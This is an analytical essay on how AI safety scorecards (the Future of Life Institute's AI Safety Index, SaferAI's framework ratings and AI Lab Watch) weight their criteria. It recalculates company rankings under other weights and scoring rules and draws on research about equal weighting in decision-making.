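The institute weights its criteria partly through its choice of domains. It made existential safety a separate domain, although it notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address companies' strategies for existential risk. One sixth of the total therefore depends on how well companies are preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that domain, and six of the nine got an F.

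Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers choose both the grades and the weights within each domain, so a panel with other concerns could reach different totals from the same evidence. This doesn't show that the grades are wrong, since people who have studied a risk for years often worry about it, and a panel without them would lack expertise.

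Mistral, which came last with 0.33 points, told Axios that the index penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Mistral's models are open-weight, so customers can download and modify them. The company argues that these customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models under independent scrutiny check the power of a few companies.

This is mainly an objection to the choice of criteria. Safeguards that a customer adds do little for Mistral's grade, and none of the 37 indicators covers the benefits of open release. One indicator is whether the company prevents people from disabling safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). This puts open release at a direct disadvantage, because such fine-tuning is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model.

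But if the current-harms indicators were weighted equally, this indicator would count for less than 2% of the total. Mistral also got an F in five of the six domains, and releasing open weights doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. This indicator probably explains a few of Mistral's lost points but not its last place.

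### SaferAI's 65 weights

SaferAI grades only what companies have written in their safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in October 2024, covered all public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper or a report on one model may describe something the company did only once. They also wanted to avoid favoring large companies that publish more.

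The paper's totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Anthropic's total is based on its May 2025 policy, before the company removed the pause commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ranking in July 2026, so the current ratings may differ from those in the paper.

SaferAI arranges its criteria in a tree. Four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) each have 25% of the weight. Each dimension splits into groups with their own percentages, and most of the groups split again. A criterion's weight in the total is the product of all the percentages on the path down to it.

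One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, as a probability multiplied by a severity. For example, a company might say it will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. SaferAI's 2025 scoring table, which the Future of Life Institute has published, contains the following weights.

| Level | Weight within its group | Share of the total |
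|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 25% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | 35% | 8.75% |
| Defining the tolerance | 80% | 7% |
| Stating it fully in numbers | 33% | 2.3% |

The appendix to Stelling and colleagues' paper has the same four weights. A company that went from no numbers to a perfect quantitative tolerance would gain 2.3 points out of 100 on this criterion.

xAI is the only company in the 2025 table with any credit for this, at 50%. It also scored 90% for stating its tolerance in words and 75% for stating it partly in numbers, and the three scores together added five points to its total. In the later appendix, xAI has 50% for stating the tolerance in words and zero on the other two, which together add only 1.2 points.

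The weights didn't change, so the loss of almost four points came from the scores. The scores may have fallen because SaferAI made its criteria stricter. The 2025 criteria refer to "most" risks, and the later ones refer to "all" of them. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the final version of its framework in August 2025. Fixed weights make scores comparable over time only if the criteria and the graders' standards also stay the same.

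The same multiplication gives the share of every other criterion. Some examples show how far apart they are.

| Criterion | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Covers the main risks known from the literature | 5.0% |
| Uses risk models to show that its thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | 3.3% |
| Commits to pausing development if safeguards fall short | 3.3% |
| Involves external auditors | 2.5% |
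| Shows that deployment safeguards are sufficient | 1.8% |
| Has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 0.8% |
| Commits not to interfere with evaluation findings | 0.2% |

In Stelling and colleagues' scorecard, the most heavily weighted criterion counts about 27 times as much as the least. They based the weights on their own judgment, which doesn't explain why covering known risks should count twice as much as external audits.

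Part of the difference comes from how SaferAI groups its criteria. Risk identification has nine criteria and risk treatment has 21, but each dimension gets a quarter of the total weight. The average criterion therefore gets 2.8% of the total in risk identification and 1.2% in risk treatment. If all 65 criteria counted equally, risk identification would fall to 14% and risk treatment would rise to 32%. SaferAI's scheme is another version of equal weighting, applied to dimensions, and it favors whichever dimension has the fewest criteria.

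Publishing the weights lets readers check their effect and calculate how much a policy change would change a company's total. In the 2025 table, for example, Anthropic scored 50% for its pause commitment, and its total would fall by 1.6 points if that score dropped to zero. Readers can't do this calculation for the AI Safety Index.

SaferAI also departs from averaging in some places, and may take the higher score when a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, strong third-party verification can replace a company's own evidence that its security measures are sufficient. Taking the higher score never produces a lower total than averaging would.

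### Presence and quality

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. This limitation matters more than any of the weights. For instance, a company can do well on external audits by promising to hire auditors, even if the auditors it picks lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

Four of SaferAI's criteria come close to covering the evidence behind a credibility grade. One is whether risk models show that the company's thresholds keep risk below its tolerance. The other three are whether the company offers proof that its security measures, deployment safeguards and protections against misaligned models are sufficient. The four together make up 8.25% of the total weight.

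A grader who cares about credibility could raise that share to 50%, or even to 100%. The total would then measure how fully companies argue that their safeguards are sufficient, but not whether the arguments are right. Nobody graded whether they are right, and weights can only change how much the existing scores count.

SaferAI gives more credit for a firm commitment ("we will") than for a discretionary one ("we may consider"). This is reasonable, because a framework is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do. But a company can score higher by firmly promising an inadequate safeguard than by tentatively proposing a good one.

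The paper is more optimistic in a footnote, which predicts that frameworks that do well on the 65 criteria will also do well on higher-level rubrics. This seems more convincing for low scores than for high ones. A framework that never explains why its safeguards would be sufficient gives graders little reason to find it credible under any weighting, but one that explains this at length could still be wrong. The highest total so far is 34%, so the scores are mostly evidence of what the frameworks lack.

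Assessing quality would be much harder because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work as intended, and companies publish little of either. Restricting the method to written commitments also lets readers check every score against the quotations and reasons that SaferAI publishes with it.

The AI Safety Index allows judgments of quality. Its reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate" and objected that detecting a dangerous model doesn't prevent it from causing harm. These are in effect judgments of credibility, which SaferAI doesn't make. But the reviewers fold them into domain grades that also depend on how much research a company publishes and how much it supports outside researchers, so readers can't separate them from the rest of the grade.

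### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is now mainly of historical interest, because its author, Stein-Perlman, stopped maintaining it in September 2025. Its criteria were actions that companies could take to improve safety, grouped into categories. He weighted both the criteria and the categories by how important he thought they were at the time, so the weights could change as the technology did.

Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on planning, which included preparing for dangerous capabilities to appear soon. Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four 0%. No company got more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hackers.

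A single author can apply the same view of what matters throughout a scorecard, which is difficult for a panel whose members grade different domains. Readers also know whose priorities the weights reflect. But nobody else can correct an unusual opinion, and the scorecard depends on one person's time.

Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 21%, but they report that AI Lab Watch gave the two companies 20% and 5%. They attribute the difference mostly to scope. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, while other scorecards also count research and reports on individual models. Two scorecards can therefore give a company different scores even if they use the same weights.

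Scorecards can agree partly because they share material. The Future of Life Institute's index uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as evidence in its existential safety domain. Its four indicators for safety frameworks are SaferAI's four dimensions, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. A high rank on both the index and SaferAI's list is therefore weaker confirmation than high ranks on two fully separate assessments.

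A criterion can have a very different weight when another scorecard borrows it. If the institute's reviewers followed SaferAI's percentages exactly when grading safety frameworks, a fully quantitative risk tolerance would make up 0.4% of the institute's total, compared with 2.3% of SaferAI's.

### Floors and the choice of weights

Neither of the two scorecards still in use caps a company's total when it fails an essential area. In July 2026, Z.ai got F's for risk assessment, existential safety and governance but passed overall with a D-. xAI also got three F's and had better grades than Z.ai for risk assessment and safety frameworks, but it failed overall. The difference came mainly from current harms, where Z.ai got a C- and xAI got an F.

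The institute's grade scale penalizes failure slightly. Going from a D- to an F lowers a domain's score by 0.7 points, about twice as much as any other step. But each domain has only one sixth of the weight, so this lowers the total by no more than 0.12.

The scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies SaferAI rated highest, show the same effect. Both companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, a weakness in robustness. The criteria for this commitment have 5% of the weight, so a zero lowers a company's score by at most five points, and strengths elsewhere can easily make up for it.

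Both groups would find it awkward to set a minimum score for essential criteria at present. If the institute required at least a D- for existential safety, six of the nine companies would fail, including Meta, which now has a D+ overall. SaferAI would struggle to set a minimum for unknown risks that any company meets, since none scored above 10%. These are reasons to report failures on essential criteria separately from the ranking, but the failures are no less serious.

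All three scorecards also leave the weights to people who choose the criteria or give the grades. None follows the Government Analysis Function's advice to base weights on stakeholders' preferences. The overlap is clearest at SaferAI, whose staff wrote the criteria, weighted them, scored the frameworks and, as the paper discloses, contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42. G42 came third, which could have happened without favoritism, because a company advised by the people who designed a test will probably write a framework that does well on it.

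## How much weights and scoring rules change the rankings

SaferAI publishes twelve companies' scores on each of its four dimensions, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with different weights or a different scoring rule. Some reasonable choices put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but no set of weights puts any of the other ten companies first.

### The same scores under three rules

The first four columns of numbers are the dimension scores, in percent, that Stelling and colleagues report. The last three are new calculations from those scores, not SaferAI's figures.

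| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 12 |
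| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5 |

Anthropic's average, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25. Its geometric mean is the fourth root of 26 × 21 × 41 × 49, which is 32.4. The averages match SaferAI's published totals to within half a point.

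Ranking companies by geometric mean swaps three pairs of neighbors, with OpenAI passing Anthropic, Amazon passing Microsoft, and NVIDIA passing xAI. Ranking them by their lowest score moves some companies further. Microsoft falls from sixth to joint ninth because it scores only 7% on risk identification, and xAI falls from eighth to joint last because it scores 5% on risk treatment. Amazon's average is similar to theirs, but its four scores are more even, all between 11% and 23%, and it never moves by more than one place.

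### First place depends on governance

OpenAI leads Anthropic by 6 points on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis and evaluation. Anthropic leads by 3 on risk treatment and 14 on governance. With equal weights, Anthropic leads overall by (3 + 14 − 6 − 7) ÷ 4 = 1 point.

Let *g* be the weight of governance, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Anthropic's lead is then:

14*g* − 10 × (1 − *g*) ÷ 3

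OpenAI and Anthropic tie when the weight on governance, *g*, is 10/52, or about 19%. OpenAI ranks first below that weight, and Anthropic ranks first above it. SaferAI gives governance 25%, so lowering that by six percentage points would put OpenAI first.

The 19% is approximate because SaferAI rounds the dimension scores to whole percentages, so each could be off by up to half a point. The crossover could therefore be anywhere from about 13% to 25%. It can't be higher than 25% because Anthropic leads by 34% to 33% in SaferAI's own totals, which use that weight.

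Rounding also matters for the geometric mean, where OpenAI leads by only 0.7 points. If all of Anthropic's scores were half a point higher and all of OpenAI's half a point lower, Anthropic would lead by 32.9 to 32.5. The criterion scores in the paper's appendix give more precise figures for the first two dimensions (26.4 and 21.4 for Anthropic, 32.4 and 28.1 for OpenAI). With these, OpenAI stays ahead however the other two dimensions were rounded, but its lead could be as small as about 0.1 points. A gap this small is no reason to think that OpenAI's framework is better. OpenAI's lead is clearer when the frameworks are ranked by their lowest score, at 28 to 21.

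SaferAI gives 25% of the weight to governance, which covers decision-making, oversight, audits, culture and transparency. These correspond mostly to adherence and assurance in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. A grader who cares mainly about whether the plan would work might leave governance out, which would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 32.7 to 29.3. But a framework also has to be carried out, and the other dimensions already get most of the weight, so 25% isn't obviously too much.

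Raising the weight of effectiveness doesn't always help OpenAI. If risk treatment had 40% of the weight and the other criteria 20% each, Anthropic would lead OpenAI 35.6 to 34.2. If risk analysis and evaluation had the 40% instead, OpenAI would lead 32.2 to 31.6. Graders who agree that effectiveness matters most could still disagree about first place, depending on whether they give more weight to the safeguards or to the thresholds that trigger them.

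Without agreement about the weights, neither company has a decisive advantage. If every way of dividing the weight among the four dimensions is treated as equally likely, as is common in SMAA, Anthropic ranks first in 57% of cases and OpenAI in 43%.

A change in a single debatable grade could have the same effect as a change in the weights. Stelling and colleagues scored the policy that Anthropic had before it removed its pause commitments. If Anthropic's 50% on the pause criterion fell to zero and every other score stayed the same, it would lose 1.6 points, more than its one-point lead, and OpenAI would rank first. If the grade fell to 25%, Anthropic would lose 0.8 points and stay just ahead. The newer policy may have gained points on other criteria, so this calculation doesn't show how it would rank.

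### Why scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both put Google DeepMind ahead. Different weights might explain this disagreement.

In SaferAI's scores, Meta leads by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on risk analysis and evaluation, and 3 on governance. Google DeepMind leads by 7 on risk treatment. If *t* is the weight of risk treatment and the other dimensions share the rest equally, Meta's lead is:

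10 × (1 − *t*) ÷ 3 − 7*t*

The two companies tie when *t* = 10/31, or about 32%, and Google DeepMind leads at any higher weight. Because of rounding, the crossover could be anywhere from just over 25% to 42%. A grader who thinks safeguards are the most important part of a framework could easily choose a weight in or above that range.

But weights alone can't explain the gap in AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Even if SaferAI's scorecard put all its weight on risk treatment, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by only 27 to 20. SaferAI's explanation, that the scorecards differ in scope, is much more plausible.

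The AI Safety Index can partly test that explanation, because one of its domains covers only safety frameworks. If scope were the full explanation, Meta should do at least as well as Google DeepMind in that domain, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The gap is much narrower than in some other domains, such as information sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+. Scope therefore seems to explain much of the difference between the companies' totals, but not why the institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's framework.

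The reviewers may have given more weight to safeguards. They credited Google DeepMind for linking its capability thresholds to recognized security levels, which falls partly under risk treatment. They praised Meta's threat modeling, as SaferAI did, but considered its handling of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They could also judge how good a commitment was, while SaferAI mainly judges whether it exists.

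The two groups also graded different versions. The institute's evidence includes frameworks that both companies published in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues describe version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which dropped several specific commitments. For instance, version 2.0 named three internal bodies that could be responsible for safety decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for this change.

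Such revisions could be enough to decide the order. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, which appear in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), Google DeepMind had 16% for governance and Meta had 15%. Google DeepMind now has 12%, while Meta still has 15%. If Google DeepMind had kept its 16%, its average would be 21.5, above Meta's 21.3. SaferAI has also made some of its criteria stricter since then, so Google DeepMind's revisions may not account for the whole drop.

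### What weights cannot change

OpenAI scores higher than Meta on all four dimensions: 32 to 23, 28 to 27, 38 to 20, and 35 to 15. It therefore ranks higher under any set of weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. It also ranks higher by geometric mean and by lowest score.

OpenAI dominates every company except Anthropic and G42. G42 beats OpenAI on governance by 38 to 35, but Anthropic dominates G42, so only Anthropic or OpenAI can come first. In 33 of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve companies, one company dominates the other, so changing the weights can't reverse their order. Four of these 33 cases depend on two companies having the same score after rounding, and more precise scores might remove the dominance.

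Dominance also depends on how a grader groups the criteria. Meta scores higher than OpenAI on two components, risk modeling (41% to 18%) and setting a risk tolerance (22% to 16%). Within risk analysis and evaluation, SaferAI gives 35% of the weight to setting a tolerance and 65% to turning it into thresholds, where OpenAI leads by 34% to 29%. If setting a tolerance had more than about 45% of the weight, Meta would score higher on the whole dimension. OpenAI would then no longer dominate Meta, although Meta would need very unusual weights to rank above it overall.

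Dominance also may not last. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, reported in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Meta led OpenAI on risk identification by 33% to 27%. A scorecard that put nearly all its weight on that dimension would have ranked Meta first among the five companies shown, but the same weights would put OpenAI first with the later scores.

### Seven versions of the ranking

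Rank stability is how little a ranking changes when weights or scoring rules vary within reason. A simple way to examine it is to list each company's rank under several versions of the scorecard. In the table below, four columns each give one dimension 40% of the weight and the others 20%. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Company | Equal weights | Identification 40% | Analysis 40% | Treatment 40% | Governance 40% | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
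|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9= |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6= |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11= |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6= |
| Magic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
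| Naver | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 9= |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11= |

Most companies stay within a place or two of their original rank. The two leaders are nine points ahead of G42 on average, a gap too wide for small changes to close. Below them, the ranks of xAI and Microsoft vary the most. xAI ranges from sixth to joint eleventh, and Microsoft from fifth to joint ninth.

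A stable rank in this table is evidence only about the versions the table includes. G42 is third in all of them, but every average gives governance at least 20% of the weight, and G42's rank depends on its governance score of 38%. If governance had less than about 14% of the weight, with the rest divided equally among the other criteria, Meta would pass G42. Without governance, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23.3 and G42 would have 19.7.

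### Spread gives some dimensions more influence

Equal weights don't give SaferAI's dimensions equal influence over the ranking, because scores vary more on some dimensions than on others. The next table shows each dimension's standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a company's score from the mean. It also shows each dimension's squared correlation with the average score, which approximates the dimension's influence on that average, as in the examples from Paruolo and colleagues.

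| Dimension | Weight | Standard deviation | Squared correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 25% | 12.0 | 0.70 |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 11.2 | 0.79 |
| Risk identification | 25% | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 6.9 | 0.60 |

Governance scores vary nearly twice as much as scores for risk analysis and evaluation, and they have more influence on the total. The difference in influence is smaller than the difference in variation because companies that do well on one dimension tend to do well on others. Risk treatment scores vary slightly less than governance scores but influence the total more, because they correlate more strongly with scores on the other dimensions.

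Rescaling the scores can change which company ranks first. If a grader divides each dimension's scores by their standard deviation, so that all four dimensions have the same spread, and then averages them with equal weights, OpenAI ranks first by a small margin. Anthropic's 14-point lead on governance becomes 1.2 standard deviations and its lead on risk treatment becomes 0.3, while OpenAI leads the other two dimensions by 0.8 and 1.0. Rescaling each dimension from 0 for the lowest score to 100 for the highest also puts OpenAI first.

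These rescaled rankings aren't more accurate, because rescaling makes each company's total depend on its competitors' scores. SaferAI's percentages at least have a fixed meaning, since 50% stands for the same level of detail on every criterion. But the reversal shows that Anthropic leads partly because companies differ most on governance.

### Hidden scores in the AI Safety Index

Outsiders can't test the AI Safety Index as precisely, because the Future of Life Institute publishes numerical scores for the totals but only letter grades for the six domains. But Anthropic led every domain in the December 2025 edition, so no weights could have moved it out of first place.

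OpenAI led on risk assessment in July 2026, so a high enough weight on that domain could in principle put it first. Its lead over Anthropic there was less than 0.4 points, because both companies got a C+. Anthropic's total was 0.38 points higher, so its combined lead in the other five domains was about 2.3 points or more. For OpenAI to rank first, risk assessment would need at least about 57% of the total weight. Anthropic's first place is much more stable in this index than in SaferAI's ranking, although the index measures more than safety frameworks.

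The order of the lower-ranked companies depends heavily on the current harms domain, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- and xAI got an F. Someone scoring only catastrophic risk might leave out this domain, which includes user privacy and watermarking.

Turning the other five letters back into points and averaging them puts xAI ahead of both companies. However, the letters are much less precise than the scores. If the institute rounds domain scores down, as it does totals, an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's six letters average 0.57 points, but its actual total is 0.88.

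Multiplying xAI's published total of 0.65 by the six domains gives 3.9 points. Its F for current harms contributed between 0 and 0.7 of those points, so the other five domains contributed between 3.2 and 3.9. The last column below shows the corresponding range for each of the three companies, divided by five to give the average per domain.

| Company | Published total | Without current harms, from letters | Without current harms, from totals |
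|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.72 |

So xAI would probably overtake both companies. It certainly would if its F was worth less than about 0.3 points, and a score that low seems likely, since the reviewers' criticisms included the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

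Even on the assumptions most favorable to xAI, the current harms domain would have to count for less than about 6% of the total, instead of 16.7%, before xAI could pass either company. The published order is therefore fairly stable for anyone who thinks current harms belong in the index. The institute could let readers test other weights properly by publishing the average score for each domain, without revealing any reviewer's grades.

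### A full test of a ranking

Neither the AI Safety Index nor SaferAI's paper reports how its ranking changes under other weights and scoring rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for this. It ranks 135 countries on how well they govern AI, with an emphasis on human rights. It gives AI policy 60% of the weight, enabling conditions such as the rule of law and data protection 30%, and civil society engagement 10%. These weights build on an exercise for the first edition, in which the core team distributed 100 points among the main parts of the index.

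The index's statistical audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Of these, 42 come from combining three choices:

- Seven ways of putting the indicators on a common scale, of which five are linear, meaning that equal differences in the original data remain equal.
- Three sets of weights: the index's own, equal weights, and random weights within a set range.
- Two scoring rules for combining the three main parts: an ordinary average and a geometric mean.

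Another four variants combine countries' ranks on the indicators instead of their scores. The last compares countries in pairs and credits each country for the parts on which it does better, much like outranking without a veto.

The audit then gives an interval of ranks for each country. Norway ranks first throughout its interval, but many other ranks are less certain.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
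|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 to 13 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

China's published rank is near the top of its interval and South Africa's is near the bottom, so other weights or scales would mostly lower China and raise South Africa. With linear scales, about a third of the countries move by five places or fewer, and about two thirds move by ten or fewer.

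Adeleke and colleagues also find that changing the scale has little effect on the rankings as long as the scoring rule is an average. Equal weights have a larger effect because they raise civil society's share of the total from 10% to a third. Using the geometric mean changes the rankings most, especially when combined with equal weights.

Using the geometric mean changed the ranking more than any other choice, even though the audit softened its penalty for uneven scores. Many countries have scores of zero on some indicators, so the audit added 50 points to each part's score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterward. For example, two equally weighted parts with scores of 0 and 80 would have an ordinary geometric mean of 0, but the extra step raises the result to √(50 × 130) − 50 = 30.6, which is closer to the average of 40.

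### Leaving out the most disruptive rule

The published intervals use only the 15 variants with linear scales and ordinary averages, which excludes all the geometric means. Each interval covers 13 of a country's 15 ranks, leaving out the highest and lowest. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this makes the intervals easier to interpret and consistent with the index's own method. They add that geometric means have such a strong effect because the data contain many zeros and many countries have uneven scores, which is to be expected when responsible AI policy is so new. In their view, letting strengths offset weaknesses remains vital at this early stage.

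Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. Methods based on ranks ignore how far apart countries are, and some also ignore the structure of the index. The paper also leaves out averages with nonlinear scales, which had little effect, so it didn't exclude only the methods that changed the ranking. It discloses the exclusions and describes the effect of geometric means in the text.

The case for leaving out geometric means is weaker. Zeros and uneven scores explain why the ranking changes, but they don't show that the change is a mistake. If a country has a zero because researchers couldn't find evidence of a policy that exists, a geometric mean makes that error worse. This is a good reason for caution, especially with data on civil society, which according to the paper vary in availability and comparability. But if the country really has no policy, the geometric mean may be lowering its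 rank as intended.

In one case, the index limits how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Governments that use AI systems with unacceptable risks lose 4% to 10% of their score, so good results elsewhere can't fully make up for the misuse. Its designers evidently don't think strengths should fully offset every kind of failure, which makes it harder to dismiss a less compensatory rule as unreasonable.

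The published intervals therefore show only how far a country's rank could move if the index kept its linear scales and ordinary averages. A second set that included geometric means would show how much the rank also depends on letting strengths offset weaknesses.

The same exclusion would make SaferAI's ranking look more stable than it is. xAI ranks between sixth and ninth across the five weighted averages in the table of seven versions. The geometric mean also puts it ninth, but the lowest score puts it joint last because it scores almost zero on risk treatment. Microsoft's worst rank falls from eighth to joint ninth when these two rules are included. Intervals that leave out such rules are too narrow mainly for companies with a serious weakness in one area, whose ranks depend most on the scoring rule.

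## The case for equal weights and the case for publishing no total

Psychologists have good evidence that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully chosen ones. If this held for safety frameworks, publishers would have little reason to argue about weights. They could also avoid the argument by publishing each company's grades without a total.

### Predicting with equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining predictors into a forecast. In one study, researchers used the test scores, college grades and college selectivity of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon to predict how faculty would later rate them. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes for this study and two others. "Fitted weights" come from a regression, which finds the weights that best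 match one set of cases. The researchers then tested those weights on new cases.

| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average human judge in all three cases and the fitted weights in two. Regression does badly with small samples because it fits the weights partly to noise. According to Dawes, it needs about 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights.

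Totals also change less than people expect when the weights change. If two predictors are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first one double correlates at 0.80 with a total that counts the second one double.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the predictors are independent and have the same spread, and each one's true weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving them all a weight of 0.5 then costs, on average, 1/48 of the outcome's variance per predictor, or about 6% with three predictors. (Wainer prints 1/96, apparently by mistake, since a uniform distribution over an interval of 0.5 has a variance of 0.5² ÷ 12 = 1/48.)

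### Do framework grades meet the conditions?

These results hold only if the forecaster knows whether a higher score on each predictor is good or bad, puts the predictors on a common scale, and avoids negatively correlated predictors. Wainer also limits the conclusion to people interested "solely in prediction".

The first condition mostly holds for safety frameworks, since better evidence and more outside scrutiny should make a framework better, other things being equal. Feasibility may be an exception, because a company can raise its feasibility grade by promising less.

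The second condition is stricter than it sounds, because Dawes standardized the predictors to give them all the same spread. Standardizing SaferAI's dimensions puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, so the equal weighting that Dawes defended would produce a different winner from SaferAI's.

There are also no outcome data, because nobody has measured whether any framework keeps catastrophic risks acceptable. Both psychologists considered equal weights usable in this situation. Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students for their future "professional self-actualization", which has no precise definition and would take at least 20 years to assess.

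The lack of data rules out fitted weights. With the rubric's seven criteria, a regression would need roughly 105 to 140 frameworks with known outcomes, far more than companies have published. The realistic alternative to equal weights is weights that people choose by judgment. Dawes also reports that equal weights did better than weights inferred from judges' own predictions in all five studies that compared them. Those judges never stated their weights, so the result doesn't show how a panel would do with a careful method such as swing weighting.

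As for the last condition, SaferAI's dimensions are all positively correlated across the twelve companies. The correlations range from 0.37 between risk analysis and governance to 0.91 between risk identification and risk analysis. Equal weights should therefore separate strong frameworks from weak ones fairly well.

### Choosing the best option

The positive correlations between criteria disappear when a scorecard is used to pick the best framework. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that a sensible person choosing one option first discards the dominated ones. Each remaining option is then better than any other on at least one criterion. With two criteria, this means the rankings on them must be exact opposites. Stillwell and Edwards also found that removing dominated options made decisions sensitive to the weights.

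Only Anthropic and OpenAI remain in SaferAI's scores, and each leads the other on two dimensions, so the correlations across all twelve companies don't help decide between them.

A decision about police ammunition shows both the value and the limits of equal weights. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the old one, and the city council accepted it.

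Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights, which settled a dispute and improved on the old bullet. But he adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated, so any weights would have selected one of those eight. McClelland reanalyzed the data using only stopping power and injury, and found that just three of the 80 bullets could come first in a weighted average. Equal weights select the middle one. Someone who gives stopping power 70% of the weight would prefer another, and would get only 65% as much value from the equal-weights choice as from that one.

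McClelland concludes that getting the order of the weights right is usually enough. A researcher compared 24 car models using the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights for 11 attributes. By the club's standards, the car ranked first with equal weights was worth 13% less than the best one. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance selected the best car. If a panel agrees that credibility is the most important criterion, using equal weights discards a judgment that could improve the choice considerably.

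### Good on average, wrong about the lopsided framework

Equal weights can work well even when the criteria interact. In a fifth study, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and grayness. The researchers calculated the true value by multiplying these features in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

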